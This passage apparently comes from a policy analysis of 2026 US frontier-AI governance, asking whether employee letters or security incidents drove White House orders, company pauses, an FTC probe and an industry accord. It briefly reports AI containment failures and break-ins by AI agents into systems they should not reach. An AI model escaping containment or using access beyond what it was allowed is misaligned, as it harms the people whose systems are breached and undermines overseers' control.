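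Some of the policy was under way before either event. The White House issued its order on voluntary testing at the start of June. In the same week, OpenAI published a blueprint for federal law and two members of Congress circulated a draft bill, according to Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also dates from June. The government had suspended two Anthropic models for several weeks and delayed an OpenAI release before the employees published their statement. The companies met officials at the White House a week after the statement appeared, but Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, describes the purpose as ending the confusion over how the government regulated frontier models, and that confusion predated the statement.

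OpenAI's pauses were responses to the incidents alone. The company cited containment failures both times, and the employees had not asked for a pause. The Federal Trade Commission, America's consumer protection agency, has opened an investigation into several AI companies, and this also seems more likely to be a response to the incidents than to the letters. Baker Botts links the agency's pressure to the recent breaches, though it quotes no official giving that as the reason. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to win rules that keep out competitors, so their letters are unlikely to have persuaded him.

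The accord's origins are harder to identify. Its first layer, which includes a promise to stop models from getting into systems they should not reach, seems to respond to the Hugging Face attack. The idea of an outside auditor could come from Amodei's essay, but it also appears in the pause letter, California's vetoed 2024 bill and the EU's code. An auditor who checks controls is also a weaker form of oversight than an evaluator with an employee's access. The strongest evidence of the essay's influence is OpenAI's promise to admit such evaluators, which Altman made in direct reply. The 2026 texts all propose that somebody should be able to control the speed of development, but no government has adopted this proposal.

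The governors of California and New York signed their frontier AI laws in 2025, before any of the summer's break-ins by AI agents, so the break-ins can't explain those laws. Crowell & Moring says the breaches helped prompt a wave of state legislation, including safety audits in Illinois.
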